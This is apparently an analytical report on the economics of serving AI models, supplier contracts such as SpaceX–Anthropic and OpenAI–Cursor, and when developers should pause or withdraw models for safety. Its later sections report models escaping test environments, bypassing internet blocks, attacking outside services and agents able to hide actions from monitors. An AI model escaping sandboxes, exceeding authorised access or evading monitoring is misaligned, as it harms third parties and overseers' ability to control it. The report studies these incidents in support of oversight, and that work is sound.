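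Running ten models might take more chips than running one for the same customers, because demand goes up and down. Suppose each of ten models needs 100 chips on average and the developer keeps another 40 per model for busy periods, for a total of 1,400. If all the customers used one model instead, and demand from the ten groups varied independently, the developer would need spare capacity of only 40 times the square root of ten, or about 126 chips, for a total of 1,126. In practice, demand from different groups tends to rise and fall together, since most offices open at similar hours, so the saving would be smaller.

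Old models also take up engineers' time. Anthropic runs Claude on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. As the software for each family changes, engineers have to check that every old model still works on the chips it uses.

A developer can avoid much of the fixed cost by loading a model only when someone wants it. Some hosts of open-weight models already keep the weights in ordinary storage, load them when a request arrives and free the chips when requests stop. At five gigabytes a second, a model with 628 gigabytes of weights, the size of Grok-1, would take about two minutes to load. The insurer could accept that delay for a claim letter, but a person talking to a chatbot probably wouldn't. Ten models that share one set of chips also have to take turns, so loading on demand works best for models that few people use.

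Anthropic's claim that cost rises linearly with the number of models it serves therefore applies to models it keeps permanently ready, and is a weaker reason for withdrawing a little-used model from everyone. Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available to subscribers since retiring it, and says it is exploring doing the same for other models as it reduces the cost and complexity. But even a cloud company has to pay to maintain a large catalogue, and AWS still retires old models from Bedrock.

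### Competition for the same chips

Keeping an old model running costs a developer that is short of chips more than the rent on those chips, because it could use them for something more profitable. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its public share offering that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had. In the first half of 2026, it took in about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving them. At that rate, 48 idle chips that rent for $840,000 a year could bring in about $5.8 million if Anthropic used them for a popular model.

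Retiring a model frees only some of its chips, because most of its customers move to the replacement, which needs chips to serve them. The developer gains the chips that were idle, plus any saved because the replacement does the same work more efficiently. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, but it attributes this partly to a lower price, so the number of chips saved is unclear.

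Keeping an old model running uses compute that could go to research or newer products. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. When Anthropic retires a model to make room for a new one, it is choosing not to take that compute from research. It does not disclose how it makes this choice.

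### Power, cloud companies and resellers

A contract for compute doesn't guarantee that the chips will be running on time. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity a developer has under contract from capacity that already has power and permits. An analyst there thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it buys from several suppliers. But the discussion also mentions growing opposition to data centres in the United States and reports that less new capacity than expected will open over the next year.

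Electricity could also limit service at busy times. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to reduce its power use when grid demand peaks, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). It could do this most easily by slowing training, which can be delayed a few hours. An insurer that uses a model to process claims can't always wait, especially if the storm that led to the claims also caused the power shortage.

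Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell it compute, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it. Amazon and Google have also invested in it. If one of these suppliers ran short of chips, it would have to choose among supplying Anthropic, supplying other customers and running its own models. How freely it could choose would depend on its contracts with Anthropic.

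A reseller can give customers a second place to get the same model, as Bedrock does for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google Cloud offers Claude in two forms. Anthropic manages one, and its own retirement dates apply. Google manages the other and sets the dates itself. A customer therefore has to know which form it uses to know when its model will be retired.

A reseller with its own schedule can keep a model available to customers such as the insurer after the developer has decided to use its own chips for something else. This also complicates an emergency withdrawal. If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in a model, it could switch off its own service at once, but it would need AWS and Google to stop the copies they manage, so the public would have to rely on more companies acting quickly.

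### Paying for chips that nobody uses

Developers order compute long before they know how much they will need. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. According to its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, it has committed to at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, and it must pay for much of this however little its customers use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Reuters, cited by IBTimes UK, reported from an earlier version of the prospectus that about 80% of a planned $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

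Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with it than it has committed to spend on cloud services. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, it had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion in services it had not yet delivered, roughly 2% of its cloud commitments. To meet its payments, the company wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

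These fixed payments can lead a developer to retire an old model or to keep it, depending on whether it has chips to spare. While chips are scarce, it has a reason to retire a little-used model and give its chips to a busier one. If it has bought too many, it pays the same for them whether they run or sit idle, so even a model with few customers is worth keeping. The insurer's business, at 15 cents a claim, would then be almost all gain for the developer.

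Anthropic could go from having too little compute to having too much. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice its annualized revenue for April to June 2026. The company warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, so the company is not about to run out of money.

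Withdrawing a popular model is expensive when the developer has surplus compute. Customers who pay by use stop paying as soon as the model stops, but the developer still owes its suppliers. In a shortage, it can recover some of the loss by giving the freed chips to another model with customers waiting, but in a surplus no other model needs them. A developer with too much compute may therefore be more willing to keep old models running, but it also has more to lose by switching off a new one.

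Anthropic has been trying to get its customers to make commitments that match its own. Kahn reports that it increasingly offers large customers lower prices if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. Such a contract guarantees Anthropic income but doesn't necessarily guarantee the customer access to any particular model. A business that agrees to pay for three years is in a good position to ask Anthropic to keep a model running for a minimum period in return.

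### A supplier that can leave on 90 days' notice

Some of Anthropic's suppliers have no multi-year commitment to it. In May 2026 it began renting compute from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops the Grok models. The first deal gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic planned to use the compute mainly to run Claude for subscribers. People using Claude could therefore notice if SpaceX took the compute back.

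According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their computing deal on 90 days' notice. The companies have since enlarged the deal and postponed the first date on which either can give notice. The table draws on Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), a newsletter comparison of the two companies' filings.

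| | Terms in May and June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers everything |
| Total to 2029 | Nearly $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice | 90 days | 90 days |

Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX could use the chips itself, since it trains and runs its own models. In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X. It suggested that the deal would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. By mid-November there were no reports that either company had given notice.

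If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, one of its agreements with Anthropic could end in April 2027 and the other in late May or June. At the full rate, a year of SpaceX's compute would cost Anthropic about $37 billion. For comparison, *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's longer-term commitments for the year to September 2027 at about $45.8 billion. Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's deals can be terminated or depend on suppliers obtaining money, buildings or approvals, and Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that spending by the end of September. Anthropic could therefore lose SpaceX's chips before their replacements arrive.

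Retiring old models would hardly help. If each of the 18 models that Anthropic listed in December used 48 chips, retiring them all would free 864 chips, or 0.4% of the number in Colossus 1. Anthropic would free far more compute by limiting how much customers can use its busiest models, or by taking compute from research. The insurer's assistant would therefore be more likely to slow down than to become unavailable.

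If Anthropic decided to retire models, its policy would leave it little time to choose which ones. It would get 90 days' notice from SpaceX and owe its customers 60, so it would have to decide within 30 days. The insurer needs 112 days to change models, so it couldn't finish in time even if it heard the news on the same day as Anthropic.

SpaceX offers similar terms to Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-weight models. Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month, and either company can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to OODA Loop's *SpaceX signs computing power deal with open source AI startup Reflection* (2026). Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are safer because they are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae.

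A customer usually can't find out which kind of contract supports its model. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, outsiders had to learn about its suppliers from those companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the filings included the Google and Amazon deals only as part of larger totals. The insurer can at least ask whether its provider could keep the model running if the provider lost its largest host.

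### OpenAI and Cursor

A model developer can also be the supplier that withdraws. OpenAI planned to stop supplying the coding tool Cursor on 12 November 2026 under a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end a contract if the other is acquired. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, and OpenAI gave notice two weeks later. OpenAI said that its contract allowed only a limited time to cancel after such a change, and that it was giving the longest notice permitted. That notice was 76 days, 36 fewer than the insurer would have needed.

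Under the cutoff, Cursor's users could keep using the existing OpenAI models until November, but OpenAI would not supply new ones, including its forthcoming model Astra. A customer in that position still has a working service, but it gradually falls behind competing services.

OpenAI had some evidence for its fear that SpaceX would break its terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) notes that Musk had admitted in court that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI also argued that its duty to make sure customers used Astra properly grew as AI became more capable. But Musk had spent years in a legal dispute with OpenAI, and SpaceX sells competing models. OpenAI was also willing to leave its existing models in Cursor for another 76 days, so it evidently did not see them as an immediate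 danger.

Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic, but complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", as The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports. Users who wanted to keep OpenAI's models could have connected their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices or installed OpenAI's own coding tool inside Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that connecting an account would not have worked for several features, including automatic code completion and agents that run in the cloud.

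The EU's switching rules would not have helped, because they don't protect customers whose provider stops supplying them (The Next Web, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models without giving a new end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). By then a careful user would already have moved to another model. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build, and two days later the companies announced that the tool would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement strengthens protections on how SpaceX and its customers can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI said technical progress by both teams had made this possible.

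Neither company has described those protections, so outsiders can't judge whether they deal with OpenAI's original concern. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its own stock market listing, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI.

The insurer could face the same problem if a rival of the model's developer bought the company that supplies the insurer's software. The insurer should ask this supplier whether its contract with the developer or cloud platform has a change-of-control clause, and insist on being told immediately if anyone gives notice under that clause.

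Cursor did have its own models to fall back on, but one of them, Composer 2, was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, Cursor told two committees of the US Congress that it would look into phasing out Chinese models. Moonshot could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.5, but pressure from the US government might still lead Cursor to stop using it.

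When OpenAI announced the cutoff, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would keep adding compute for Claude in Cursor. Claude now runs on SpaceX's chips, and SpaceX sells access to Claude through Grok Build, so each company has a reason not to cut the other off in a dispute. This might also make Anthropic slower to restrict SpaceX if SpaceX misused Claude.

### Should the owner of the chips be able to stop a model?

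The company that hosts a model can shut it down without the developer's help, by disconnecting the servers or turning off their power. This could be useful in an emergency if the developer refuses to withdraw a profitable model, or if an intruder takes over the systems the developer uses to control the model.

However, a host is badly placed to decide when to cut off service. A host that only rents out chips can see that they are busy, but it usually can't see what a model is telling its users. It may also have no way to turn off one model and leave the others running. If SpaceX had disconnected Colossus 1 because of a fault in a single Claude model, subscribers using other models there could have lost service too. But a reseller such as AWS manages the service itself, so it can remove one model from its catalogue.

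The largest hosts also sell competing models. SpaceX, or any cloud company that competes with Anthropic, could call a price dispute a safety concern. A developer would be reluctant to give these hosts a broad right to stop its models, and its customers should be wary of such a right too. But a host that earns $3.1 billion a month from a developer has a strong reason to ignore a real danger.

Renting from several hosts protects customers if one host fails, but it makes this second way of stopping a model less effective. If a Claude model were running in several companies' data centres, all of those companies would have to act to stop it. If any of them hesitated, the model would stay available there, and the developer could move the model's work to that company.

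Governments can also restrict a developer through the companies that host its models. UA.News reports that the US Commerce Department has announced an interim rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. A Chinese developer that rents American chips to run a hosted model might have to find other chips quickly or suspend the service. The rule applies to access to chips, unlike the June order against Anthropic, which controlled access to particular models.

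A contract could give a host a narrower emergency role. It could require the host to disconnect a named model within an hour if the developer or a court asks, and forbid the host from disconnecting it on its own judgement except to protect its data centre. The developer could then stop a model even after losing control of its own systems, and the host could not use safety as an excuse to take back its chips. If the developer refused to act, someone independent of both companies would need the power to make the request.

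## How availability commitments affect a decision to pause for safety

O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers would find it harder to withdraw a dangerous model as more people came to depend on it. Dependence also grows as users put the model to more sensitive purposes. Switching the model off breaks customers' applications and damages the developer's reputation. The developer loses revenue during the outage, and some customers may move to a competitor permanently. Customers may also sue if their contracts don't clearly allow the withdrawal.

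These costs can affect a developer's decisions long before anything goes wrong. A company that wants to avoid a shutdown may never build the tools for a quick one, or may set too high a threshold for using them. Competition makes this worse, because a cautious developer that withdraws its model bears these costs and also loses customers to less cautious rivals.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough to control advanced AI. But they do not treat handing work to AI as a loss of control in itself, since people may keep the authority to decide and the means to replace the system. By that standard, an insurer is in a much better position if its staff can still settle claims without its AI assistant.

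### Deciding before the emergency

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to settle, before an incident, what will trigger a restriction, what customers will use instead, and which contract terms permit the restriction. A developer that writes its triggers in advance can consider the danger without pressure from thousands of customers to restore the service.

A trigger can also come before any harm occurs. In O'Brien and colleagues' pathogen example, the developer would act even if someone had designed only a harmless organism, as long as the work used the same skills as designing a pathogen.

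The plan has to specify who can decide to shut a model down. In their example of the model that hijacks customers' requests, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team shuts the model down without waking them, because the company's written plan allows it. They compare this with Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord.

A trigger that is too sensitive causes needless outages, and staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high threshold for shutting the model down.

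OpenAI now has a trigger of this kind for its own research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if the evidence is still unclear.

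OpenAI requires this monitoring when its stronger models use tools in training or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools. Interrupting a training run or an evaluation does not take a working product away from customers. If the same 30-minute rule applied to the model behind the insurer's assistant, every false alarm would stop claims work unless a fallback took over.

A safety pause can do less damage if it stops only one user's task and lets everyone else carry on. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it if the model seems to be getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary.

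### When is withdrawal worthwhile?

A simple calculation shows how dependence and fallbacks affect the decision. Withdrawing a model is worthwhile if the expected harm it avoids is greater than the loss to the people who depend on the model:

*p* × *H* > *L* × (1 − *f*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model will cause the harm if it stays available, and *H* is the size of that harm. *L* is what those who depend on the model would lose if it were paused and they had no fallback, and *f* is the share of that loss a fallback would prevent.

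Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. If withdrawing it would cost the people and organisations that depend on it $150 million, leaving it on has the lower expected cost. If they have a fallback that covers 60% of that loss, withdrawal would cost them only $60 million and would be the better choice. Any fallback that covers more than a third of the loss would be enough to make withdrawal worthwhile.

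On the same figures, withdrawal without a fallback makes sense only if the probability of the harm exceeds 3% ($150 million divided by $5 billion). With the 60% fallback, the threshold falls to 1.2%.

Now suppose the model becomes twice as popular, so the loss to dependants rises to $300 million while the danger stays the same. Even with the 60% fallback, withdrawal would cost them $120 million, more than the $100 million it saves. Fallbacks would have to cover more than two-thirds of the loss to make withdrawal worthwhile. A developer whose customer base is growing therefore can't assume that fallbacks that were good enough a year ago are still good enough.

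A developer can often do better than either leaving a model alone or withdrawing it. Suppose it could block the one dangerous use, which would avoid 70% of the expected harm and cost legitimate users $20 million:

| Action | Expected harm avoided | Loss to dependants | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model, no fallback | $100 million | $150 million | −$50 million |
| Withdraw the model, 60% fallback | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
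| Block the dangerous use | $70 million | $20 million | $50 million |

On these figures, the block is the best choice, but only if it works. If attackers found a way around it and it prevented only half of the expected harm, its net benefit would fall to $30 million, and withdrawal with a fallback would be better.

### The developer's own sum

The developer bears only part of the harm its model causes, so it can reach a different answer if it counts only its own losses. Suppose it expects damages claims and lost business to cost it a tenth of the $5 billion, or $500 million. With a 2% chance of harm, withdrawing the model would save the developer an expected $10 million.

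Against that, the developer would lose $30 million in revenue during the withdrawal and owe $5 million in contract penalties. Almost all the lost revenue would be lost profit if it had to keep paying for its chips. If most customers moved to one of its older models, it would lose only $9 million in revenue, but it would still owe the penalties if its contracts promised the newer model. It would owe no penalties if the contracts had a safety exception.

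| What customers can use instead | Developer's cost with penalties | Developer's cost with a safety exception |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from this developer | $35 million | $30 million |
| The developer's older model | $14 million | $9 million |

The developer gains from withdrawing the model only in the last case, where withdrawal costs it less than $10 million. In this example, neither the older model nor the safety exception is enough on its own to make withdrawal worthwhile for the developer. The public would gain in all four cases if dependants had the 60% fallback. Society as a whole would still be $10 million better off after subtracting the developer's $30 million in lost revenue. The penalties don't change that total, because the developer pays them to customers.

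Contract penalties are the smaller part of the developer's cost here, which is realistic because most service-level agreements require only small payments. An availability commitment can still tip a close decision, but lost sales are usually a stronger reason to keep a model running.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share this cost through a mutual fund, like the clubs in which shipowners insure one another. If the developer in the example had a safety exception but no older model to offer, the fund would have to repay more than two-thirds of the developer's $30 million loss. Members would need rules against free riding, and they might take less care before release if the fund paid too generously.

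The developer's calculation can also favour withdrawal too much, because it leaves out most of the $60 million that those who depend on the model would lose. A developer worried about lawsuits might switch off an old model that earns it very little, even though a hospital relies on it and the danger is slight.

### Where these sums mislead

Nobody can measure the 2% probability in the example, because serious harm from AI models is too rare to provide a reliable frequency. One expert could reasonably estimate 1% and another 2%. With the 60% fallback, the 1% estimate favours leaving the model on and the 2% estimate favours withdrawing it. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding the break-even probability than for deciding whether the actual probability is higher.

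The formula also holds only if withdrawal prevents all of the harm. If attackers could do half the damage with a rival's model, withdrawal would avoid only $50 million of expected harm but cost $60 million. O'Brien and colleagues similarly warn that open-weight models may soon match the abilities that led a developer to restrict its hosted model.

An average can give a small chance of disaster the same weight as a certain moderate loss. Many businesses would be hurt by losing $100 million, but they could recover. O'Brien and colleagues focus mainly on catastrophes, which they define as harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption to the world's political order. No refund or later correction could make up for such an event, so a developer has good reason to withdraw a model even when the probability of catastrophe is below the break-even figure.

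A short suspension while the developer investigates may be worthwhile even when a permanent withdrawal would not be. The developer can turn the model back on the next day if the alarm was false, but withdrawing the model after someone has copied and circulated a pathogen design cannot undo that.

### Legal and voluntary duties to withdraw a model

European law can require a company to withdraw an AI system whatever its contracts say. Article 20 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in pricing life and health insurance. If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and tell the businesses that use it. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate and inform the authorities.

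These duties do not apply yet. When they do, they will fall on the provider of the finished system, which is usually the software company rather than the developer of the model inside it. The insurer's assistant probably won't count as high-risk, because it handles claims for burst pipes. For high-risk systems, Article 20 gives the provider a choice of remedies, so repairing the system may be enough.

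Since August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Before making a request, its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, so Article 93 is better suited to a danger that develops over weeks than to one that needs action the same day.

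A request from the Commission would probably also protect the developer under the compliance clause in its contracts. A developer whose contracts lack a safety exception therefore has a reason to wait for a request instead of acting on its own judgement.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires more of the developer. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take suitable measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. But each company defines acceptable risk for its own models, so the code does not set a common threshold for action.

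#### What the developers promise

OpenAI says its responses to unacceptable safety risks will include "slowing or stopping our development or deployment" of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The commitment covers models already in use as well as those in training. But OpenAI decides what is unacceptable, and its example of keeping the commitment is a pause in training.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that version 3.0 dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

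The change reflects the competitive problem that O'Brien and colleagues described. One company's pause may achieve little if a close rival continues with fewer precautions. But a pledge that applies only when the company is well ahead is weakest in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together, which would let a developer pause without falling behind its rivals.

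### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet.

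| Pause | What stopped | Did customers lose access? | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Some uses of frontier models in research; two weeks of training on models meant for release; the largest planned training run | No sign of it | The training after two weeks; the largest run later in August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Probably not | Training and internal use on 1 October |
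| Anthropic, summer | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | No sign of it | The evaluations and most of the training by 31 August |

#### OpenAI's first pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each type of work separately before resuming it.

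OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, along with a significant number of smaller jobs. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Fortune reported that work on customer products continued during the pause.

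Customers could still use ChatGPT during the pause, but OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

#### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped the run and later extended the pause to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model to get answers. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved.

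The evidence suggests that the pause in "inference with tool-use" did not include customers whose applications let a model search the web or run code, although the phrase could be read literally to include them. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October. No report describes customers losing a model because of the pause.

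OpenAI counts the 11 days from 20 September, when it stopped the first training run. It decided on the wider pause later, so that pause may have been shorter. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI made that decision hours after disclosing other incidents involving government websites. OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

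OpenAI ended the pause based on its own tests. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found ways to do so. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training, but did not announce this until 23 October, more than three weeks later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published results from an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. The review found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that outside auditors help test a model before a developer restores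 it to customers. Such checks would also be useful after a training pause.

#### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It restarted them after adding monitoring that can block a model's attempt to escape and setting rules for outside testers. For several weeks, it also paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk environments. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but Anthropic was still reviewing some environments.

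The company had already slowed other work that spring. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Customers had to wait for improvements but could keep using the existing models.

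### Do companies pause training more readily than they withdraw products?

The record from 2026 fits this claim. All these pauses affected training, testing or internal work. Anthropic also said in April that it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, as Gizmodo notes. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Neither company took a working product away from its customers in any of these cases.

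In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while running without its usual cyber safeguards. Some of Anthropic's partners also use the model without those safeguards. Anthropic paused its evaluations of unreleased models until new protections were in place, but in its 31 August statement it did not announce a suspension for these partners. It said it was still developing safety practices for them.

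Anthropic may have had good reasons not to suspend its partners' access. Some organisations use models without cyber safeguards for defensive work, and cyber evaluations are unusually likely to provoke this behaviour because they push a model to get around obstacles thousands of times. But the partners were already using the model, so a suspension would have disrupted their work immediately. O'Brien and colleagues would expect a developer to hesitate in a case like this.

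The most recent withdrawal of a widely used model on safety grounds, the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, took a government order. Anthropic's chief executive had reportedly resisted withdrawing the model voluntarily. In April 2025, however, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter its users. The earlier version was ready to replace it, so few people lost anything they depended on. This matches the worked example, in which a good fallback makes withdrawal much less disruptive.

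These cases don't prove that dependence was the reason. The 2026 incidents mostly happened in tests of models that lacked their normal safeguards, so pausing the tests was the most direct response, while customers of Claude Fable 5 were using a version with safeguards. Testing the claim fairly would require a serious fault in a popular product that its developer could withdraw without an order, and none of the summer's incidents was clearly such a case. Companies may also restrict products in small ways that outsiders never notice.

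Developers have good reasons to stop a model during training even if they are equally willing to withdraw it after release. A model in training has no customers, so *L* in the formula is close to zero apart from the cost of delay. The developer can also fix the problem before anyone builds on the model. But developers still need to be able to withdraw a product, because some faults appear only after release.

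A long training pause can also affect customers indirectly. Suppose a platform has fixed the retirement date of the model behind the insurer's assistant, and a safety pause delays the replacement by two months. The insurer could lose the old model before it has time to test the new one. The platform could prevent this by postponing the retirement by the same amount, provided the old model is safe.

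### When withdrawal is itself dangerous

Some people may be safer if a faulty model stays on for a while. O'Brien and colleagues, who favour giving developers more power to restrict their models, acknowledge that pulling a model could put people at risk and say the concrete consequences still need research.

In a hypothetical case, hospitals use a model to decide the order in which doctors read 20,000 scans a day. Without it, delays would cause one extra death for every 10,000 scans, or two a day. Someone then discovers a 1% chance that attackers will use the same model to kill 1,000 people, so the expected toll is ten deaths.

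If withdrawing the model prevented the attack, it would prevent more deaths than it caused only if the hospitals were without the model for less than five days. If the hospitals brought in extra doctors who could prevent three-quarters of the deaths from delay, the limit would rise to 20 days. The developer could save even more lives by keeping the model available only to the hospitals, as long as attackers couldn't get in through the hospitals' accounts.

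Withdrawing a model that finds software flaws could also hurt people who defend computer systems, because they would lose a tool while attackers may continue with others. During the September pause, OpenAI's agents showed how useful such a model can be when they tested OpenAI's defences and found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the underlying error in February without realising that it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

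OpenAI could not have run those tests if it had stopped every use of its models. A pause may therefore need to allow the work required to end it, under closer supervision than usual.

The danger of sudden withdrawal is a good reason to have fallbacks, approved lists and narrower restrictions. It is a weaker reason to promise never to withdraw a model, because hospitals that rely on the model would be just as badly off if the service failed by accident. For some uses, no fallback may be good enough. O'Brien and colleagues say that for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than planning for its failure.

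### Writing a safety exception

A promise of availability needs an exception for emergencies, but a vague exception can make the promise almost worthless. The exceptions in OpenAI's and Microsoft's retirement policies set no threshold for how serious the problem must be, so a developer could describe an ordinary commercial decision as a safety measure. Anthropic's policy has the opposite weakness. Its notice period has no exception, so a developer that took it seriously might hesitate to permanently remove a dangerous model.

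The insurer's software company could ask for a more precise clause, along these lines:

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence of serious harm to people or computer systems; cost, capacity and commercial disputes do not count |
| Decision | The developer's safety team can act alone and at any hour |
| Scope | The narrowest restriction that deals with the danger |
| Explanation | Notice at once, and reasons within seven days |
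| Payment | A refund for lost service, but no further penalty |
| Return | After testing that an outside evaluator has checked |
| Exit | The customer can leave without charge after 30 days |

The seven-day rule lets the developer pause a model before explaining why. If a full explanation would help attackers, the developer could give the details to the outside evaluator and send customers a summary. Refunding customers for the lost service is fair and costs the developer little compared with the sales it loses anyway.

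The term on return deliberately has no deadline. Customers often want the provider to promise to restore service within a set time, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that such a promise could pressure a developer to bring back a model that is still dangerous. They recommend exempting exceptional cases from promises about repair times and uptime. The right to leave protects the insurer better than a deadline that the developer can meet only by taking a risk.

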